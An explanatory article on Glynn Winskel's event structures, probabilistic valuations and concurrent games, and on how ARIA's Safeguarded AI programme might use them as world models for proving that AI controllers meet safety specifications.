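# Glynn Winskel's event structures as world models for Safeguarded AI

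## Glynn Winskel and the Safeguarded AI programme

An event structure is a mathematical model of a process in which several things can happen at once. It consists of a set of events, a partial order that specifies which events must happen before others, and a rule for which finite sets of events can occur together. The British computer scientist Glynn Winskel has developed the theory since his doctoral thesis of 1980. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the UK's public agency for high-risk research, now funds a project called "Event Structures as World Models". It is part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that set out to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. Alex Kavvos, Associate Professor in Logic and Programming Languages at the University of Bristol, leads the project.

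In this programme, a world model is an explicit mathematical description of the environment in which an AI system acts. The proposal is to write such descriptions as event structures. ARIA's current list gives the project's title, lead and status ("active") but no description, so any assessment of its merits has to rely mostly on Winskel's mathematics and the programme's stated needs.

### Winskel's career

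Winskel studied mathematics at Emmanuel College, Cambridge, and mathematical logic at Oxford before turning to computer science at Edinburgh, according to the college's *Professor Glynn Winskel*. His Edinburgh thesis, listed in his *Publications*, was *Events in Computation*. Computers are usually described as machines that pass from one overall state to the next. When many machines run at once, none of them has access to an overall state, and the order of two distant events may not matter. Winskel took events, rather than states, as basic. A year after the thesis, he published *Petri Nets, Event Structures and Domains* with Mogens Nielsen and Gordon Plotkin. Paquet and Winskel (2026) still cite that article when they introduce event structures in *Concurrent Strategies as Street Fibrations*.

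Winskel then held short posts at Aarhus in Denmark and Carnegie-Mellon in the United States, and taught at Cambridge for four years. In 1988 he became a professor at Aarhus. According to the CV in Academia Europaea's *Glynn Winskel*, he stayed there until 2000 and spent the last six years as founding director of BRICS (Basic Research in Computer Science), a centre with a budget of more than a million dollars a year. His textbook *The Formal Semantics of Programming Languages* came out in 1993. Tobias Nipkow later worked on a machine-checked version, which covers half the book according to the CV, and called his article on it "Winskel is (almost) Right".

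Winskel returned to Cambridge in 2000 as Professor of Computer Science. In May 2011 he began a five-year European Research Council grant for a project on "Events, Causality and Symmetry", as a process algebra blog reported in *ERC Advanced Grant to Glynn Winskel* (2011). That same year he and Silvain Rideau published *Concurrent Strategies*, which began a theory of two-player games whose moves are events. Much of his work since has been on this theory, which is relevant here because an AI system and its environment can be treated as the two players in a game.

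The Royal Society's *Professor Glynn Winskel FRS* mentions two applications of event structures: verifying cryptographic protocols, and analysing relaxed memory in chip design, where a processor lets memory operations take effect in a different order from the one in the program. Both applications concern digital systems that people designed, but a world model may also have to describe weather, machinery and human beings. Among the titles in Queen Mary University of London's *Publications*, the closest to this are a handful of papers from 2012 and 2013 that Winskel wrote with Vincent Danos and others on rule-based models, which biologists use for networks of molecular reactions. The list also includes a steady series of papers on probability, starting with *Probabilistic Event Structures and Domains* (2004), by Daniele Varacca, Hagen Völzer and Winskel.

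Winskel retired from Cambridge in 2020 and became a professor at Strathclyde. From 2021 to 2024 he was Chief Scientist at Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and his article *Domain Theory meets Interaction*, from that time, gives the address of Huawei's research centre in Edinburgh. He surveyed the theory of games and strategies for the April 2025 issue of a computer-science newsletter, and SIGLOG recommended the survey as "very instructive" in its *Newsletter April 2025* (2025). His 2026 paper with Hugo Paquet gives his affiliation as Queen Mary University of London. In *Glynn Winskel* (2026), the university's Centre for Fundamentals of AI and Computational Theory reported his talk on the paper at a conference in Ljubljana.

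### How the Safeguarded AI scheme works

ARIA began the programme because it believed that existing ways of limiting the risks of advanced AI had serious weaknesses, and that researchers had put very little effort into quantitative guarantees, meaning proved bounds on how likely a system is to do harm. ARIA still made that case on its *Safeguarded AI* page in April 2025.

Suppose a neural network, the controller, is to run the pumps of a flood reservoir by reading the water level and picking a pump setting. Engineers first write a world model, which describes the levels the water can reach, how each pump setting affects the level, and how much rain may fall and with what probability. They then write a specification, a formal statement of acceptable behaviour, which might require that the chance of an overflow during the season be at most one in ten thousand. The last part is a proof certificate,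 which ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes as an efficiently checkable argument that the controller, combined with the world model, satisfies the specification.

Finding such an argument can be very hard while checking it is fairly easy. Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham, who leads another project in the programme, works on a kind known as supermartingale certificates. In the simplest version the certificate is a function V that gives every state s of the world model a number, never below zero. In every state where the reservoir has overflowed, V(s) must be at least 1. In every other state it must satisfy

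E[V(s′) | s] ≤ V(s),

where s′ is the state that follows once the controller has acted and the rain has fallen, and E stands for the average over what the rain may do. A quantity that starts small and never rises on average will seldom reach 1. The probability that it ever does so is at most V(s₀), its value in the starting state s₀. If V(s₀) is 0.0001 or less, the specification holds. Somebody, or some AI system, has to find V, perhaps with a great deal of computation. The checker has only to confirm the inequalities and need not trust whoever found the function.

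The proof is only about the model, so if the engineers forgot a stream that also feeds the reservoir, the certificate is still valid and the reservoir may still overflow. ARIA therefore asked for a mathematics that can "soundly over-approximate" real applications, which means that the model allows for everything the real system can do and possibly more. But if the model allows too much, such as every conceivable flood, even a good controller cannot get a certificate. Much therefore depends on what the language used to write world models can express, and on whether it keeps proofs about large models feasible. Event structures are a candidate for part of that language.

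### What TA1.1 was to deliver

ARIA split the programme into three technical areas and opened with a £3.5 million funding call for the first, TA1 (ARIA, 2024). TA1.1 is the theory strand of that area. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, held a two-day meeting on it in Birmingham in March 2024, under the heading "Compositional World Modelling", and wrote up the meeting in *Programme Discussion Report* (Dalrymple, 2024). "Compositional" means that people can build a large model by joining smaller ones.

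ARIA asked TA1.1 to define languages, including their notation and exact meaning, in which teams of people and later AI systems could write world models, specifications, controllers and certificates. Other parts of the programme were to take over these languages once they existed and use them to model actual systems, such as power grids or reservoirs. ARIA funded 22 projects in TA1.1, which together were meant to produce "a single artefact that is a dissertation-length definition of these languages". The projects range from work on string diagrams, a graphical notation for processes, to work on Petri nets, an older model of concurrent systems closely related to event structures.

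The event-structure project's results have to fit into a common definition with those of 21 other teams, most of which start from different mathematics. An elegant theory that stands alone would therefore be of limited use to ARIA.

### How the programme changed between 2024 and 2026

The original thesis was Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI: Constructing safety by design* (2024). Part of the plan was to fund the training of frontier AI models (the most capable ones) to behave in ways that suit verification. ARIA has since dropped that part. In a May 2026 blog post, *Safeguarded AI*, Dei Vilkinsons, whose company HASH takes part in the programme, wrote that ARIA had moved the money elsewhere because frontier AI had advanced so fast that such training no longer looked like a precondition for using the mathematical tools. A company's blog is a weak source for an agency's motives, though ARIA's own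 revised thesis links to a post on "AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot".

That revised thesis, version 2.0, appeared under Nora Ammann. In it ARIA describes TA1 as "Tooling", an open-source mathematical assurance toolkit that fleets of AI agents are meant to use to produce formally verified software and other artefacts quickly and in bulk. In 2024 the programme mainly sought guarantees for AI systems. By 2026 it also planned for AI systems to do much of the modelling and proving for critical computer systems and the physical systems that computers run. Cybersecurity has also become more prominent. On its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA announces eight new projects, with £22 million in total funding, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Their targets include the containment of AI agents and the code on millions of Android devices.

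ARIA kept TA1.1 after the change but broadened its question, which is now how to expand the types of systems that people can formally model, write safety specifications for and equip with proof certificates. The intended output is still the single dissertation-length definition. In August 2026, ARIA listed 15 of the 22 theory projects as active and seven as closed. The list does not distinguish projects that ran their full term from any that ARIA may have ended early.

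The new direction looks mildly favourable for event structures. The theory has already been applied to protocols and processor memory, which are much closer to the cybersecurity work of 2026 than to the open-ended environments that a guarantee for advanced AI in general would have to cover. But a programme that wants proofs about existing code quickly may be less interested in new foundations.

### Who leads the project, and what is known of Winskel's part

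An earlier version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page for the theory teams listed Kavvos's project as "Two-dimensional Kripke Semantics and World Models". Kripke semantics is the standard way of giving meaning to logics of possibility and necessity, and the two-dimensional form adds evidence to changes of state. By November 2025, ARIA listed "Event Structures as World Models" under Kavvos's name instead. Both titles appear sixteenth in a list of 22, with the same projects around them, so this is almost certainly one grant with a new name. ARIA gives no reason for the change in its lists.

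The University of Bristol's *Dr Alex Kavvos* page lists Kavvos as principal investigator, uses the project's original title, and dates it from 15 September 2024 to 14 September 2025. ARIA still listed the renamed project as active eleven months after that end date. Most likely the project was extended and Bristol has not updated its page, but neither institution's page mentions an extension.

Kavvos's public work since 2024 gives few hints of what the new title covers. The University of Bristol's *Talks* lists eight talks on two-dimensional Kripke semantics between February 2024 and November 2025, and none with event structures in the title. *Relational Dualities and Bisimulation* (Kavvos, 2026), written with one co-author, acknowledges a grant from ARIA. The paper is about bisimulation, a strict sense in which two systems behave alike, and aims to provide a way to reason from statements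 about one system to statements about another. That could well be useful for comparing world models, but the paper does not propose event structures as world models.

No primary source gives Winskel a role in the project. ARIA names only Kavvos, but this is weak evidence by itself, since the current list has only the leads for all 22 projects. The earlier page is slightly stronger evidence because it named further members of many teams but none for Kavvos, though the project then had its old title. Bristol's page does not mention Winskel, and Kavvos thanks only Kohei Kishida in the 2026 paper. The introduction and conclusion of Paquet and Winskel's paper do not mention ARIA, AI or world models, and neither does Queen Mary's report of the talk. Winskel may have advised Kavvos informally, but the sources show only that the project has taken up, at least in its title, a theory that Winskel developed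 over more than four decades. Winskel has made no known public statement on AI safety.

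## How event structures describe a process

### Events, causes and consistent sets

The three parts of an event structure have standard symbols: E for the set of events, ≤ for the partial order, and Con for the collection of finite sets that can occur together. Each event is a single occurrence, so a pump that starts twice contributes two events. The order is causal dependency: e′ ≤ e means that e can happen only if e′ has happened. Winskel, in *On Probabilistic Distributed Strategies*, calls the sets in Con consistent and imposes four axioms:

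- Every event depends on only finitely many events.
- Every event is consistent by itself, so E contains no impossible events.
- Every subset of a consistent set is consistent.
- If a set is consistent and one of its events depends on e, the set is still consistent after the addition of e.

The first axiom excludes any event that can occur only after infinitely many others. Winskel (1983), in *Event Structure Semantics For CCS and Related Languages*, called processes with such events unnatural in computer science, because infinitely many events would have to occur in a finite time. He left continuous processes as an open problem. A rising water level is continuous, so a modeller has to divide it into events such as "the level passes two metres".

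A configuration is a consistent set of events that contains every event its members depend on. It represents a state of the process, or its history up to some moment. Two events are concurrent if they can occur in the same history and neither depends on the other.

Suppose a warehouse robot gets a request (s) and then either goes (g) or halts (h). Separately, a monitor reports that the battery is low (b) or sound (c). Then s ≤ g and s ≤ h, g conflicts with h, and b conflicts with c. Con contains every set of events that includes neither conflicting pair. The request side allows four sets of events (the empty set, {s}, {s, g} and {s, h}) and the battery side allows three (the empty set, {b} and {c}). Combining any request set with any battery set gives a configuration, so there are 12 configurations. Four are maximal, meaning that nothing more can happen.

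The events g and b are concurrent, so this robot does not check its battery before it sets off. A designer could require the check by adding the dependency c ≤ g. The axioms then rule out going on a low battery, so the designer does not need to state separately that g and b are inconsistent. If {g, b} were consistent, the fourth axiom would make {g, b, c} consistent, and the third would then make {b, c} consistent, but {b, c} is inconsistent.

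Con can also express limits that no list of conflicting pairs can. If three robots share two chargers, any two can charge at once but all three cannot.

### Partial orders instead of sequences

Event structures are "truly concurrent" models of computation, meaning that they represent concurrency or causality directly. Many other models are interleaving models, which treat "A and B happen in parallel" as "A then B, or B then A". *On probabilistic stable event structures* (Ghahremani and Bradfield, 2020) describes this broad divide.

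In the robot example, each maximal configuration has three events. The request must come before the robot's choice, but the battery report can come first, second or last. That gives three orderings for each of the four outcomes, or 12 complete orderings. The example also has 12 configurations, but the two numbers soon differ in larger cases. Ten concurrent events have 3,628,800 orderings and 1,024 configurations, while the event structure lists only ten events and no dependencies. Because the number of configurations still grows exponentially, using an event structure greatly reduces the work of an analysis only if the analysis can consider a few events at a time.

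Interleaving also loses information. Two jobs, A and B, that run on separate machines have the same possible orderings as two jobs that share one machine and can go in either order, but their event structures differ. The separate machines give two concurrent events, with configurations ∅, {A}, {B} and {A, B}, which form what Winskel, in *Event Structures*, calls a "little square". The shared machine gives two conflicting branches, one in which B depends on A and one in which A depends on B. A world model may well need this distinction, for example if a plant is safe when two valves open one after the other but not when they open together.

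### Adding probability

A valuation v assigns to each finite configuration the probability that a run includes at least the events in that configuration. Suppose the request is certain, the robot goes with probability 0.9 and halts with probability 0.1, and the battery is low with probability 0.2 and sound with probability 0.8, independently of the robot's choice. Each cell below gives the value of v for one of the 12 configurations.

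| | No battery report | Low (b) | Sound (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No events on the request side | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| s | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| s, g | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| s, h | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The chance that the robot goes on a low battery is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The values of all 12 configurations add up to far more than 1, because a run that reaches {s, g, b} also counts towards the smaller configurations it contains, such as {s} and {s, g}. The values of the four maximal configurations, in the bottom right corner, add up to 1.

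Since the values overlap, a modeller cannot choose them freely. Winskel requires that v(∅) = 1 and that, whenever finite configurations x₁, …, xₙ all contain a configuration y,

v(y) − Σ (−1)^(|I|+1) v(⋃ xᵢ for i in I) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the nonempty sets I of indices for which the union is a configuration. This is the inclusion-exclusion rule from elementary probability. The left side, which Winskel calls the "drop", is the probability that a run includes y but none of x₁, …, xₙ in full, and a probability cannot be negative. It is enough to check the cases in which each xᵢ adds a single event to y.

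At {s}, the drop for the extensions by g and by b is 1 − 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.18 = 0.08, the chance that the robot halts and the battery is sound. If the 0.18 were 0.05, the drop would be −0.05, and no process could have those probabilities. The extensions by g and by h conflict, so their union is not a configuration and the drop is 1 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 0. If halting had probability 0.05 instead of 0.1, the drop would be 0.05, the chance that the robot gets a request and never responds.

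The condition allows concurrent events to be statistically dependent. With the other three numbers fixed, the chance of going on a low battery could lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.2. A value other than 0.18 would mean that the choice and the battery are correlated although neither causes the other, perhaps because the modeller has left out a common cause. In *Probabilistic Event Structures and Domains*, Varacca and colleagues showed that such correlations can arise when one renames and hides events. This freedom is useful for an incomplete model of the world, but it can make the condition laborious to check. If 20 events could come next and all could occur together, a single instance of the drop condition would have more than a million terms. Independence removes most of that work because the drop becomes a product, as in the battery example, where 0.08 is 0.1 × 0.8.

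### The link to Petri nets and domains

Event structures became central to the theory of concurrency because they connected two older theories. Carl Petri's nets describe a system using transitions and places that hold tokens. A transition can fire when all its input places hold tokens, and it then removes those tokens and puts new ones on its output places. Dana Scott's domains, which give meanings to programs, are partial orders in which one element lies above another if it contains more information about the program's result. Nielsen, Plotkin and Winskel (1981) showed how to turn a net into an event structure and the event structure into a domain.

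Nielsen and colleagues began with finite nets in which no place ever holds more than one token. Such a net can run forever. For example, a machine with two places, "idle" and "working", and two transitions, "start" and "finish", runs in a loop. The net's unfolding represents this loop as a history without cycles, in which the first start, the first finish and the second start are separate events. To decide whether two firings are the same event, they compared the sequences of firings that led up to them. Two sequences represent the same event if one can be turned into the other by swapping neighbouring independent firings, or by dropping or adding a firing that the last one did not need. An event is therefore a firing together with the history that caused it. Where two transitions compete for one token, the unfolding has two conflicting events.

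One gets the event structure from a net by discarding the places and keeping the events, their causal dependency and their conflicts. This loses detail, since different nets can give the same event structure. The configurations, ordered by inclusion, then form a domain, with no further loss because one can recover the events from the order alone. Each event corresponds to a "complete prime", an element that lies below a combination of others only if it lies below one of them. The robot's 12 configurations include five complete primes, {s}, {s, g}, {s, h}, {b} and {c}, one for each event. The configuration {s, b} is not a complete prime, because it lies below the combination of {s} and {b} but not below either of them.

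The paper also translated a property called confusion, in which an event elsewhere in the net can create or remove a choice between two transitions. Gilles Kahn and Plotkin, working on domains, had arrived at a condition equivalent to the absence of confusion independently of Petri. Without confusion, choices are local, as they are for the robot, and each choice can have its own probabilities. Varacca and colleagues started from that case in 2004, and the drop condition now also covers event structures with confusion.

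The practical benefit for Safeguarded AI is that an engineer can write a compact Petri net with loops and still reason about its unfolding. Petri nets and event structures are also competing languages for world models, but here the engineer uses both.

### A meaning for Milner's CCS

Robin Milner's Calculus of Communicating Systems (CCS) is a small language for processes that interact by synchronising. Milner gave each program a tree of possible sequences. In 1983 Winskel gave each program an event structure, built from the event structures of its parts.

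Winskel's example is a machine that accepts one coin and then delivers one item, and a customer who can insert one coin. If they run in parallel, the customer may put the coin into this machine, but the machine may also take a coin from somebody else, and the customer may spend the coin elsewhere. A "synchronization algebra", in effect a table, specifies which kinds of event can combine, what kind of event results, and which events can occur alone. The events of the combined system are those that the table allows. Each configuration of the system is a set of these events in which the machine's parts form a possible history of the machine and the customer's parts form a possible history of the customer.

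The result has five events: the machine's sale to the customer, its sale to somebody else, the customer's purchase elsewhere, and two deliveries, one for each way the machine can get its coin. The sale between the machine and the customer conflicts with both outside transactions. Milner's tree for the same system has ten steps, because it repeats events for every order in which they can happen.

Winskel proved that interleaving his event structures gives back Milner's trees, so the new semantics contained the old one. It also distinguished some programs that have the same tree. For example, the machine and customer in parallel have the same tree as a sequential program that lists every possible order of their events, but a different event structure.

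This kind of construction is close to the compositional modelling that ARIA wants from TA1.1. Changing the table changes the form of communication without changing the rest of the theory. But the programme needs proofs, and a semantics only assigns meanings. Winskel listed the step from event structures to proof rules among the "loose ends" of the 1983 paper.

### What causal reasoning proves about a security protocol

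Crazzolara and Winskel (2001), in *Events in Security Protocols*, derived proof rules for one class of systems and used them on the Needham-Schröder-Lowe protocol. This protocol lets two parties, Alice and Bob, confirm over an open network that they are talking to each other. Each has a public key, with which anybody can encrypt a message, and a private key, which is needed to read it. The protocol has three messages:

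1. Alice sends Bob a fresh random number m and her name, under Bob's public key.
2. Bob sends back m, a fresh number n of his own and his name, under Alice's public key.
3. Alice sends back n, under Bob's public key.

Any number of sessions can run at once, and an attacker can read every message, split messages up, combine them into new ones, encrypt them, and decrypt them with any leaked key. By the theorem, if Bob has completed a session, apparently with Alice, and no message on the network contained Alice's private key at the start, then Alice carried out a matching session with Bob, with the same m and n, and sent the last message before Bob received it.

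The proof works by finding the first event that breaks a rule. The rule is that every message on the network that contains n also contains Bob's reply, the encrypted block with m, n and Bob's name. It holds just after Bob sends the reply, because n is fresh and appears nowhere else. It no longer holds just before Bob receives the third message, which contains n without the block, so some event in between must have been the first to break it.

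Crazzolara and Winskel then went through the kinds of event that the protocol allows and the attacker can perform. The attacker cannot open the block without Alice's private key. The only event that fits is an agent, in a session with Bob, sending n back encrypted with Bob's key. That event depends on the same agent having earlier received an encrypted message containing n and Bob's name. The rule still held then, so the message must have been Bob's reply to Alice. The agent is therefore Alice, and the number she started with is m.

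The second message must include Bob's name. The original protocol left it out, and Lowe found that this let an attacker in the middle defeat both secrecy and authentication.

The argument covers any number of sessions in any order, but it traces only a handful of events back to their causes. Crazzolara and Winskel point out that describing a process by its overall states hides these dependencies. Their proof uses a kind of Petri net, and a separate theorem shows how to turn the net into an event structure. The proof assumes that nobody can break the encryption or guess a random number. They left a probabilistic version, without the assumption about encryption, for later work. The case analysis was manageable because the protocol and the attacker together have few kinds of event. A power grid or a hospital would have many more, and somebody would have to be sure that the list of them was complete.

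### Events with alternative causes

In a partial order of causes, an event can happen only after everything below it has happened. The order can therefore express that an event needs several causes together, but not that any one of them is enough. Many events have such alternative causes. For example, *Event Structures* describes a lamp with two switches in parallel, either of which can light it.

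The plain model has to split such an event into copies, one for each cause. This did no harm to the coin machine, where each delivery follows one sale and the sales exclude each other, but with the lamp, somebody may close both switches. Marc de Visme, a computer scientist at Université Paris-Saclay, has worked on this problem with Winskel. Their paper *Strategies with Parallel Causes* explains that the maps relating one event structure to another cannot send two consistent events to the same event, so the copies must conflict. Their *Causal Unfoldings and Disjunctive Causes* (2023) gives the example of two doctors whose treatments are each enough to kill a patient. "Death by the first treatment" and "death by the second" would have to exclude each other, although both doctors may be responsible.

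The split can also distort probabilities. In an example from *On Probabilistic Distributed Strategies*, two watchers each wait for a different signal from the environment, and each should respond with the same move, such as raising an alarm. Either signal should make the alarm certain. But the two copies of the alarm conflict, so their probabilities after both signals cannot add up to more than 1. The modeller has to set these probabilities without knowing which signals the environment will send. The best symmetrical choice is to give each copy one half, but then a single signal fails to raise the alarm half the time. This is a serious error in a safety model. If the shared event were an accident that either of two faults could trigger, the model could understate the risk from a single fault by half.

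Winskel's older "general event structures" allow alternative causes directly, because they list the sets of events that are enough to enable each event. But hiding events, as one does to remove internal communication after joining two models, can leave a set of histories that no general event structure describes. For example, suppose that e needs either b and c together or d alone, and that a conflicts with b. Any history with both a and e must then contain d. After b is hidden, {c, e} and {a, c} are both possible histories, and both fit inside the larger history {a, c, d, e}. In a general event structure, their union {a, c, e} would then have to be a history too, but it can't be one here because it lacks d.

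De Visme and Winskel's repair keeps the copies and adds an equivalence relation that records which copies stand for the same event. Equivalent copies no longer have to conflict. The lamp has two compatible copies of "lit", and the alarm is certain after either signal. A modeller can also give the two watchers different chances of success. Hiding works too, so these models still compose. However, the theory is more complicated. If a second event depends on the first switch, the second switch and the lamp, it has two possible minimal histories, one for each way of lighting the lamp. De Visme and Winskel call the general construction of such histories "surprisingly involved".

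### Quantum Petri nets

Researchers are still extending the theory. *Non-deterministic, probabilistic, and quantum effects through the lens of event structures* (Fernandes, de Visme and Valiron, 2024) studies Winskel's probabilistic and quantum event structures directly as a model of how programs run, which few had done before. *Quantum Petri Nets with Quantum Event Structure semantics* (Joachim, de Visme and colleagues, 2025), which Winskel co-wrote, applies the translation of nets into event structures to quantum computation. Its model replaces the numbers in a valuation with operators on quantum states, and a quantum form of the drop condition ensures that these operators yield proper probabilities. A quantum net unfolds much as an ordinary one does.

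One of the paper's aims is relevant to large models of any kind, including models of a reservoir or a power grid, where quantum effects will hardly matter. A condition on whole configurations can require exponentially many checks, which Joachim and colleagues consider unwieldy for verification. They therefore attach the operators to single transitions and give an almost local test for the drop condition. They also define ways to join quantum nets and give a sufficient condition for the joined net to keep some of the properties it needs.

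## Concurrent games as models of an agent and its environment

In the robot example, the robot chooses only two of the five events, going (g) and halting (h). The request (s) and the report of a low (b) or sound (c) battery come from outside. A concurrent game is an event structure with a label on each event to mark this difference, + for a move of Player and − for a move of Opponent. In the robot's game, g and h are Player's moves and s, b and c are Opponent's, with the same dependencies and conflicts as before. The players do not have to take turns, and a move of one can be concurrent with a move of the other.

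### Process and environment

Winskel (2016), in *Distributed Games and Strategies*, offers "Process vs. Environment" as one of several readings of the two players. Player represents the part of a system that somebody controls and could program, while Opponent represents the unforeseeable and uncontrollable environment. The article does not mention AI agents, but reading Player as an AI agent is a small extension, since an AI controller is also a process that acts on an environment it does not control. In Safeguarded AI's terms, the game then describes what can happen in the world, a strategy for Player describes the controller, and a winning condition gives the specification.

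The name Opponent fits even an environment that isn't hostile, because a winning strategy has to succeed whatever the environment does, even if it does nothing. A safety guarantee requires this, but it also means that the strategy must handle every move the game allows the environment, however unlikely.

### What counts as a strategy

A strategy has its own event structure, S, because it may need more events than the game has. Suppose the robot waits for a battery report of either kind and then halts. Either b or c can then cause h, so S contains one copy of h that depends on b and another that depends on c. A map σ from S to the game A sends both copies to h and every other event to itself. In general, σ must preserve which player makes each move, send configurations to configurations, and never send two events in one configuration to the same event.

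A map of this kind could still let Player restrict Opponent unfairly. Winskel (2022), in *Making Concurrency Functional*, therefore adds two conditions:

- Receptivity: if x is a configuration of S, and σx ⊆⁻ y for a configuration y of A, then exactly one configuration x′ of S satisfies x ⊆ x′ and σx′ = y.
- Innocence: if e → e′ in S, and e is Player's move or e′ is Opponent's, then σ(e) → σ(e′) in A.

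Here σx ⊆⁻ y means that y adds only Opponent's moves to σx, and e → e′ means that e′ depends on e with no event in between. Receptivity ensures that Player never blocks a move that the game allows Opponent. Innocence means that the only direct dependencies a strategy can add are those of Player's moves on Opponent's. The robot may wait for c before it goes, but it cannot delay the battery report until it has gone. *Games and Strategies as Event Structures* (Castellan, Clairambault and colleagues, 2016) uses the name "courtesy" for this condition because "innocence" has another meaning in older work on games.

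### When the robot wins

A winning condition is a set W of configurations of the game. For the robot, let W contain every configuration that meets two requirements: g and b do not both occur, and if the request and a battery report have both arrived, the robot has gone or halted. A strategy is winning if σx is in W for every configuration x of S in which Player has no move left. Winskel calls such configurations +-maximal. If Player can still move in x, σx need not be in W, because the robot may be about to do what the condition requires.

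A hasty robot goes once s has occurred, while a careful one goes once both s and c have occurred and halts once both s and b have occurred. Each robot has six +-maximal configurations.

| Configuration | Hasty robot | Careful robot |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | win | win |
| {b} | win | win |
| {c} | win | win |
| {s} | can still move | win |
| {s, g} | win | cannot occur |
| {s, g, b} | loss | cannot occur |
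| {s, g, c} | win | win |
| {s, h, b} | cannot occur | win |

The hasty strategy is not winning, because the battery may turn out to be low. The careful strategy wins in all six cases. A robot that never acts would lose at {s, b} and {s, c}, but one that halts after every request would win. If the designers want the robot to be useful as well as safe, they have to add a requirement that it go when the battery is sound, because checking that a strategy is winning doesn't reveal a missing requirement.

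### Probabilities when the environment has none

The chance of a low battery belongs to the environment, so it has no place in the robot's strategy. Winskel gives a probabilistic strategy a valuation v in which v(x) is conditional on the Opponent moves in x. As before, v(∅) = 1. The extra condition is

v(x) = v(y) whenever x ⊆⁻ y,

so that a move by Opponent never changes the value. The drop condition now applies only to extensions by Player's moves. It would fail for Opponent's, since ∅, {b} and {c} all have value 1 and the drop would be 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

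Suppose the robot ignores the battery and, after a request, goes with probability 0.9. Then {s, g} and {s, g, b} both have value 0.9. To get actual probabilities, we multiply these values by those of a strategy for Opponent, which has its own valuation. If the request is certain to happen and the battery is low with probability 0.2, the robot goes on a low battery with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, as in the original example.

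The hasty and careful robots are deterministic, which means that consistent moves by Opponent always lead to consistent moves by Player. All their configurations have value 1. The hasty robot therefore fails with probability 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. The careful robot never fails, whatever the environment's probabilities are.

The extra condition requires concurrent moves of different players to be statistically independent, so a game rules out the correlations from omitted causes that an ordinary valuation permits. If cold weather both drains the battery and makes the robot more likely to halt, the modeller has to include the cold as a move of Opponent on which the robot's choice depends. This makes causes more explicit, but it also makes the model harder to write when nobody knows what they are.

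### Which games one side must be able to win

A game is "determined" if either Player or Opponent has a winning strategy. Determinacy would help an engineer who has failed to find a safe controller. If none exists, the environment in a determined game has a single strategy that defeats every controller, and that strategy could show what goes wrong.

Donald Martin proved in 1975 that sequential games are determined if their winning conditions are Borel sets, a very broad class. Winskel reports a version for concurrent games, from work with Julian Gutierrez, that needs two more hypotheses. The game must be race-free, which means that whenever Player and Opponent each have a possible move, the two moves can occur together. It must also have bounded concurrency, which means that no move of one player is concurrent with infinitely many moves of the other. The result fails in general if either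 hypothesis is dropped.

The robot's game satisfies both, but not every game does. Suppose a robot and a person each want the only free charger, and whoever takes it excludes the other. Player wins if the robot gets it. Receptivity means that each side's strategy must allow for the other being first, so neither has a winning strategy. Such races are common in the physical world, but a modeller can often remove one by making the robot's move a request that the environment grants or refuses.

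A specification that bounds a probability can't be expressed through winning and losing alone. For games with numerical payoffs, Winskel reported determinacy only where every configuration is finite, and determinacy for probabilistic strategies was still a conjecture. These theorems also prove only that a strategy exists, without giving a practical way to find it.

### Composition and copycat

Suppose the robot's controller has two parts. A sensor turns a low (l) or normal (n) voltage into the report b or c, and a planner turns the report and the request into the action g or h. The voltages form a game A, the reports a game B, and the requests and actions a game C. The dual A⊥ is A with Player and Opponent swapped, and A⊥ ∥ B is A⊥ and B side by side. A strategy from A to B is a strategy in A⊥ ∥ B. The sensor is a strategy from A to B and the planner is a strategy from B to C, so the sensor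 makes the moves b and c as Player, and the planner receives them as Opponent's moves.

Composition takes two steps. The first, synchronisation, pairs each configuration of the sensor with every configuration of the planner that has the same moves in B, and each pair inherits the dependencies of both. This gives l → b → h and n → c → g, and both actions still depend on s. Synchronisation excludes any pair whose dependencies form a loop. Castellan and colleagues give the example of a drug dealer who waits for the money and a buyer who waits for the drug, so neither moves.

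The second step hides the shared moves, b and c. This leaves a strategy from A to C in which h depends directly on l, and g depends directly on n.

For any game A there is a "copycat" strategy from A to itself. In A⊥ ∥ A every move appears twice, once for each player, and copycat makes Player's version wait for Opponent's, like a relay that forwards messages with a delay. Composing a strategy with copycat should change nothing, and Silvain Rideau and Winskel proved in 2011 that this holds exactly when the strategy is receptive and innocent. Strategies that meet both conditions are therefore the ones whose behaviour is unchanged by delays in communication. For example, a program might be written to block its user from clicking until a computation is done. With a relay between them, the user can click at any time, and the restriction disappears.

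For the same reason, Player can't put its own independent moves in order. If a plant is safe only when valve 1 opens before valve 2, a controller can't just send the commands in that order, since they may arrive in the opposite order. The game has to include a move in which the environment confirms that valve 1 is open, so that the second command can wait for it.

Winning strategies also compose. A strategy from A to B is winning if, whenever the outcome in A is in A's winning set, the outcome in B is in B's. Winskel shows that if the sensor and the planner each win, the whole controller does too. Separate teams could therefore prove their parts and combine the results, which is the kind of compositional proof ARIA wants. However, the theorem covers only requirements of this "if A, then B" form. The requirement "never go when the voltage is low" connects a particular move in A with one in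 C, so the designers would have to represent the voltage in C too or check the composed strategy directly.

### Deadlocks that hiding conceals

Hiding keeps large models manageable, but it can also remove the evidence of a failure. *The Mays and Musts of Concurrent Strategies* (Castellan, Clairambault and Winskel, 2021) gives an example that can be restated with a dispatcher and an alarm. The dispatcher sends a warning unpredictably on channel 1 or channel 2, but the alarm listens only to channel 2. If the warning uses channel 1, the system gets stuck and the alarm stays silent. A second dispatcher always uses channel 2, so it always sets off the alarm.

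After the channels are hidden, the two systems have the same event structure, with a single event "alarm" that depends on no other event. The only +-maximal configuration is {alarm}, so the faulty system would pass a check of the winning condition.

The article uses an older distinction between tests that a system may pass, because some run succeeds, and tests that it must pass, because every completed run succeeds. Hiding preserves what a system may do but not what it must do. In a safety case, hiding therefore preserves a requirement that something never happen, since any bad visible move is still there, but it may not preserve a requirement that something happen, such as an alarm or an emergency stop.

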